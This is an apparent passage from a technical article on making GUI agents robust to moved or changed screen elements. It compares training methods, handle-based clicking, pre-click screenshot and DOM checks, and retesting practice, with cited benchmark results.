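VISTA raised the ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 52.7% to 65.8%. Much of that gain may come from reinforcement learning in general, because on a newer family of Qwen models VISTA beat the standard method by only 0.9 to 2.0 points. Qiu and colleagues also report better accuracy on the least favorable crops and fewer flips between crops. Unlike the rank-8 training, which lowered ordinary accuracy, VISTA raised the 8B model's score on ScreenSpot-v2 from 91.7% to 95.5%.

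For small targets, *Phi-Ground Tech Report* describes a simpler change to the training data, which is to shrink each screenshot and place it on a white canvas of random size. This significantly improved accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro.

Crops and canvases move everything in the screenshot together, so a model trained on them could still find a button by its neighbors and miss it when only the button moves. The reported gains also come from benchmarks with fixed layouts. Anyone who adopts these methods to handle moved elements still has to run a layout perturbation test.

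### Using handles instead of coordinates

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang and colleagues ran ten open-source agents on five cases in which a popup, a carousel or a late advertisement changed the page before the click. The seven agents that clicked coordinates failed every case, while the three that used handles, which the browser resolves at the moment of the click, failed none. One of the seven, Midscene, reads the page's structure but still clicks coordinates, so reading the structure did not by itself prevent these failures.

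Handles can also help when nothing moves, because the model no longer has to work out where an element is. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 152 tasks in Android apps. In one setting, the agent chose the action from a screenshot and took the coordinates from the XML file that describes the interface. In the other, it inferred the coordinates from the screenshot. The table shows success rates in percent, with and without interruptions such as battery warnings and permission requests.

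| Agent | Coordinates from | No interruptions | With interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | XML | 80.3 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Screenshot | 45.3 | 41.3 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | XML | 59.9 | 27.0 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | Screenshot | 56.6 | 19.7 |

Without interruptions, the XML coordinates raised the score of Gemini, a general-purpose model, by 35 points. They raised the score of AgentCPM-GUI, a model trained for phone interfaces, by only 3.3 points, or five tasks. A team should therefore measure how often its own model misses before rebuilding the agent around handles.

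The interruptions covered the screen or sent the agent elsewhere, so these results don't measure the effect of moving elements. The XML setting also differs slightly from using handles, because the agent looks up an element's position and then taps that point. If the element moves between the lookup and the tap, the agent will still tap the old position.

Handles can still break when the DOM changes, as they do in recorded web scripts. A handle that matches the wrong element without an error is worse than one that matches nothing. A handle built from the visible label and the element's type still works after most restyling, but it can fail if the label changes or a second element of the same type has the same label. The agent should check that exactly one element matches and, if not, read the page again. If it falls back on coordinates instead, it will again depend on fixed positions.

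A handle also doesn't help the agent judge whether it should still click. All ten agents in the *Atomicity for Agents* comparison failed when the page's content changed, for example when a price rose above the user's limit while the purchase button stayed in place.

### Looking again before the click

An agent that has to use coordinates can check, just before it clicks, whether the screen still matches its earlier screenshot. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Wenpeng Xu measured the delay between screenshot and action on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The delay averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds, long enough for a banner to load.

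Xu's check works as follows:

1. When the model has chosen a point, the software takes a new screenshot.
2. It cuts out a 160 × 160 pixel square around that point from the old and new screenshots, and calculates their structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images.
3. If the score is below 0.92, it cancels the click.
4. It also cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the square have changed noticeably.

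The last step is to check for new windows with titles that suggest a warning. In Xu's tests, ordinary changes such as cursor movement left the similarity above 0.97, while a different window over the target lowered it to about 0.54.

On the sign-up page, a 60-pixel move should be easy to detect because it would change more than a third of the square around the Submit button. A 24-pixel icon is harder because it fills only about 2% of the square. If the icon moves 100 pixels away, its disappearance may not change the square's average similarity enough to detect, and its new position covers only 0.06% of the screen. Both comparisons could miss the move, so a page full of icons needs a smaller square.

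The check takes less than 0.1 seconds, about half of it for the new screenshot. A canceled click adds a much longer delay because the agent usually has to look at the page and decide again. If that takes another 6.5 seconds and the software cancels one click in ten, the check and the repeated decisions add an average of about 0.75 seconds per click. The software can avoid some of this delay if it can find the same button in the new screenshot without running the model again, as in Chen and Wang's test with the displaced button.

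Xu found no false alarms in 30 ordinary runs, but 30 runs can't rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent. The runs also took place on a desktop where little was changing on screen. In a 1280 × 800 viewport, 0.2% of the pixels is an area of about 45 × 45 pixels, so a small animated advertisement could cancel every click. The thresholds need adjusting on the pages where the agent will work.

Comparing screenshots can't detect a change that leaves no visible trace, such as a transparent element placed over a button. Jiang and colleagues' check covers this case by monitoring the page itself. While the model is deciding, the browser records added or removed elements and changes to text, selected attributes, and element size. If it has recorded any change by the time of the click, the software cancels the click and alerts the user.

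The check for page changes was tested on an OpenAI sample agent in 14 cases, with ten runs each. The agent failed at least once in every case without the check, but never acted on an outdated page with it. Telling the agent in its prompt to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step, but the page could still change in the roughly 0.13 seconds between the check and the click. The check can also stop the agent for harmless updates, such as a refreshed advertisement.

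This kind of monitoring can miss an element that moves without changing size. The browser tool that reports size changes doesn't report such a move, and Jiang and colleagues' list of monitored attributes appears to leave out the one that holds inline styles. A script that moves a button with a CSS transform might therefore leave no record. Reading the target's bounding box again just before the click would catch the move.

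### What site owners can change

Site owners can reduce late movement on their pages. Chrome's layout-stability audit for agents measures Cumulative Layout Shift. The audit doesn't run an agent, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a particular click will hit its target.

The practical fixes to the page are the same ones that help human visitors, such as reserving space for images and advertisements before they load. Jiang and colleagues also suggest keeping advertisements away from the main controls. A steadier page would cause fewer false alarms in the checks above, so agents that check the page before clicking would lose less time. But an agent that clicks remembered positions would still fail after the next redesign.

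### Running the test again

After any repair, the agent needs a new test, because a good result on the old pages may only mean that it has learned those pages. The tester should set aside the following before training starts:

- **New seeds.** Fresh random shifts on the training pages reveal whether the model has memorized particular altered versions.
- **New websites.** Pages from sites that are absent from the training data show whether the improvement carries over. Holding out only single pages is a weaker check.
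- **New kinds of change.** A model trained on shifted buttons should also face shuffled buttons, narrower windows and other scale factors.
- **Unchanged pages.** These reveal lost accuracy. They should include an outside benchmark such as ScreenSpot-v2 as well as the originals of the perturbed pages.

TimeWarp, a benchmark that recreates the same web tasks in six historical versions of an interface, provides some support for testing on new kinds of change. Agents tuned on one version did badly when the layout changed, according to a secondhand summary in the tianpan.co blog post *The GUI Agent That Clicked the Right Button on the Wrong Screen*.

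The retest report should give the hit rates on both unchanged and perturbed pages, because the net drop alone can be misleading. Suppose an agent hits 90% of targets on unchanged pages and 74% after 80-pixel shifts. After training, it hits 80% and 72%. The net drop has halved, from 16 points to 8, but the agent is worse on both kinds of page. The tester can compare the old and new agents by running both on the same perturbed pages and applying McNemar's test to the outcomes.

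Showing that a repair reduced the net drop is harder than showing that it raised the hit rate, because a change in the drop is a difference between two differences. UI-TARS-1.5's net drop was 6.2 points with direct instructions at 70% scale. With 390 pages and independent errors, the margin of error on a change in that drop would be about 5 points either way, so a repair that halved the drop could go unnoticed. Reducing the margin to 3.1 points, half the drop, would take about 1,000 pages.

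The retest should also include changes that could break the repair. If the agent now uses handles, the tester should include pages with renamed identifiers, reordered elements and duplicate labels. If the agent now checks the screen before clicking, the tester should move some targets after the screenshot. On other pages, the tester should change only an advertisement and count how often the agent cancels a click needlessly. After the single-click tests, the tester should run whole tasks with the same step and time limits as before, because an agent that avoids every stale click may still run out of time.
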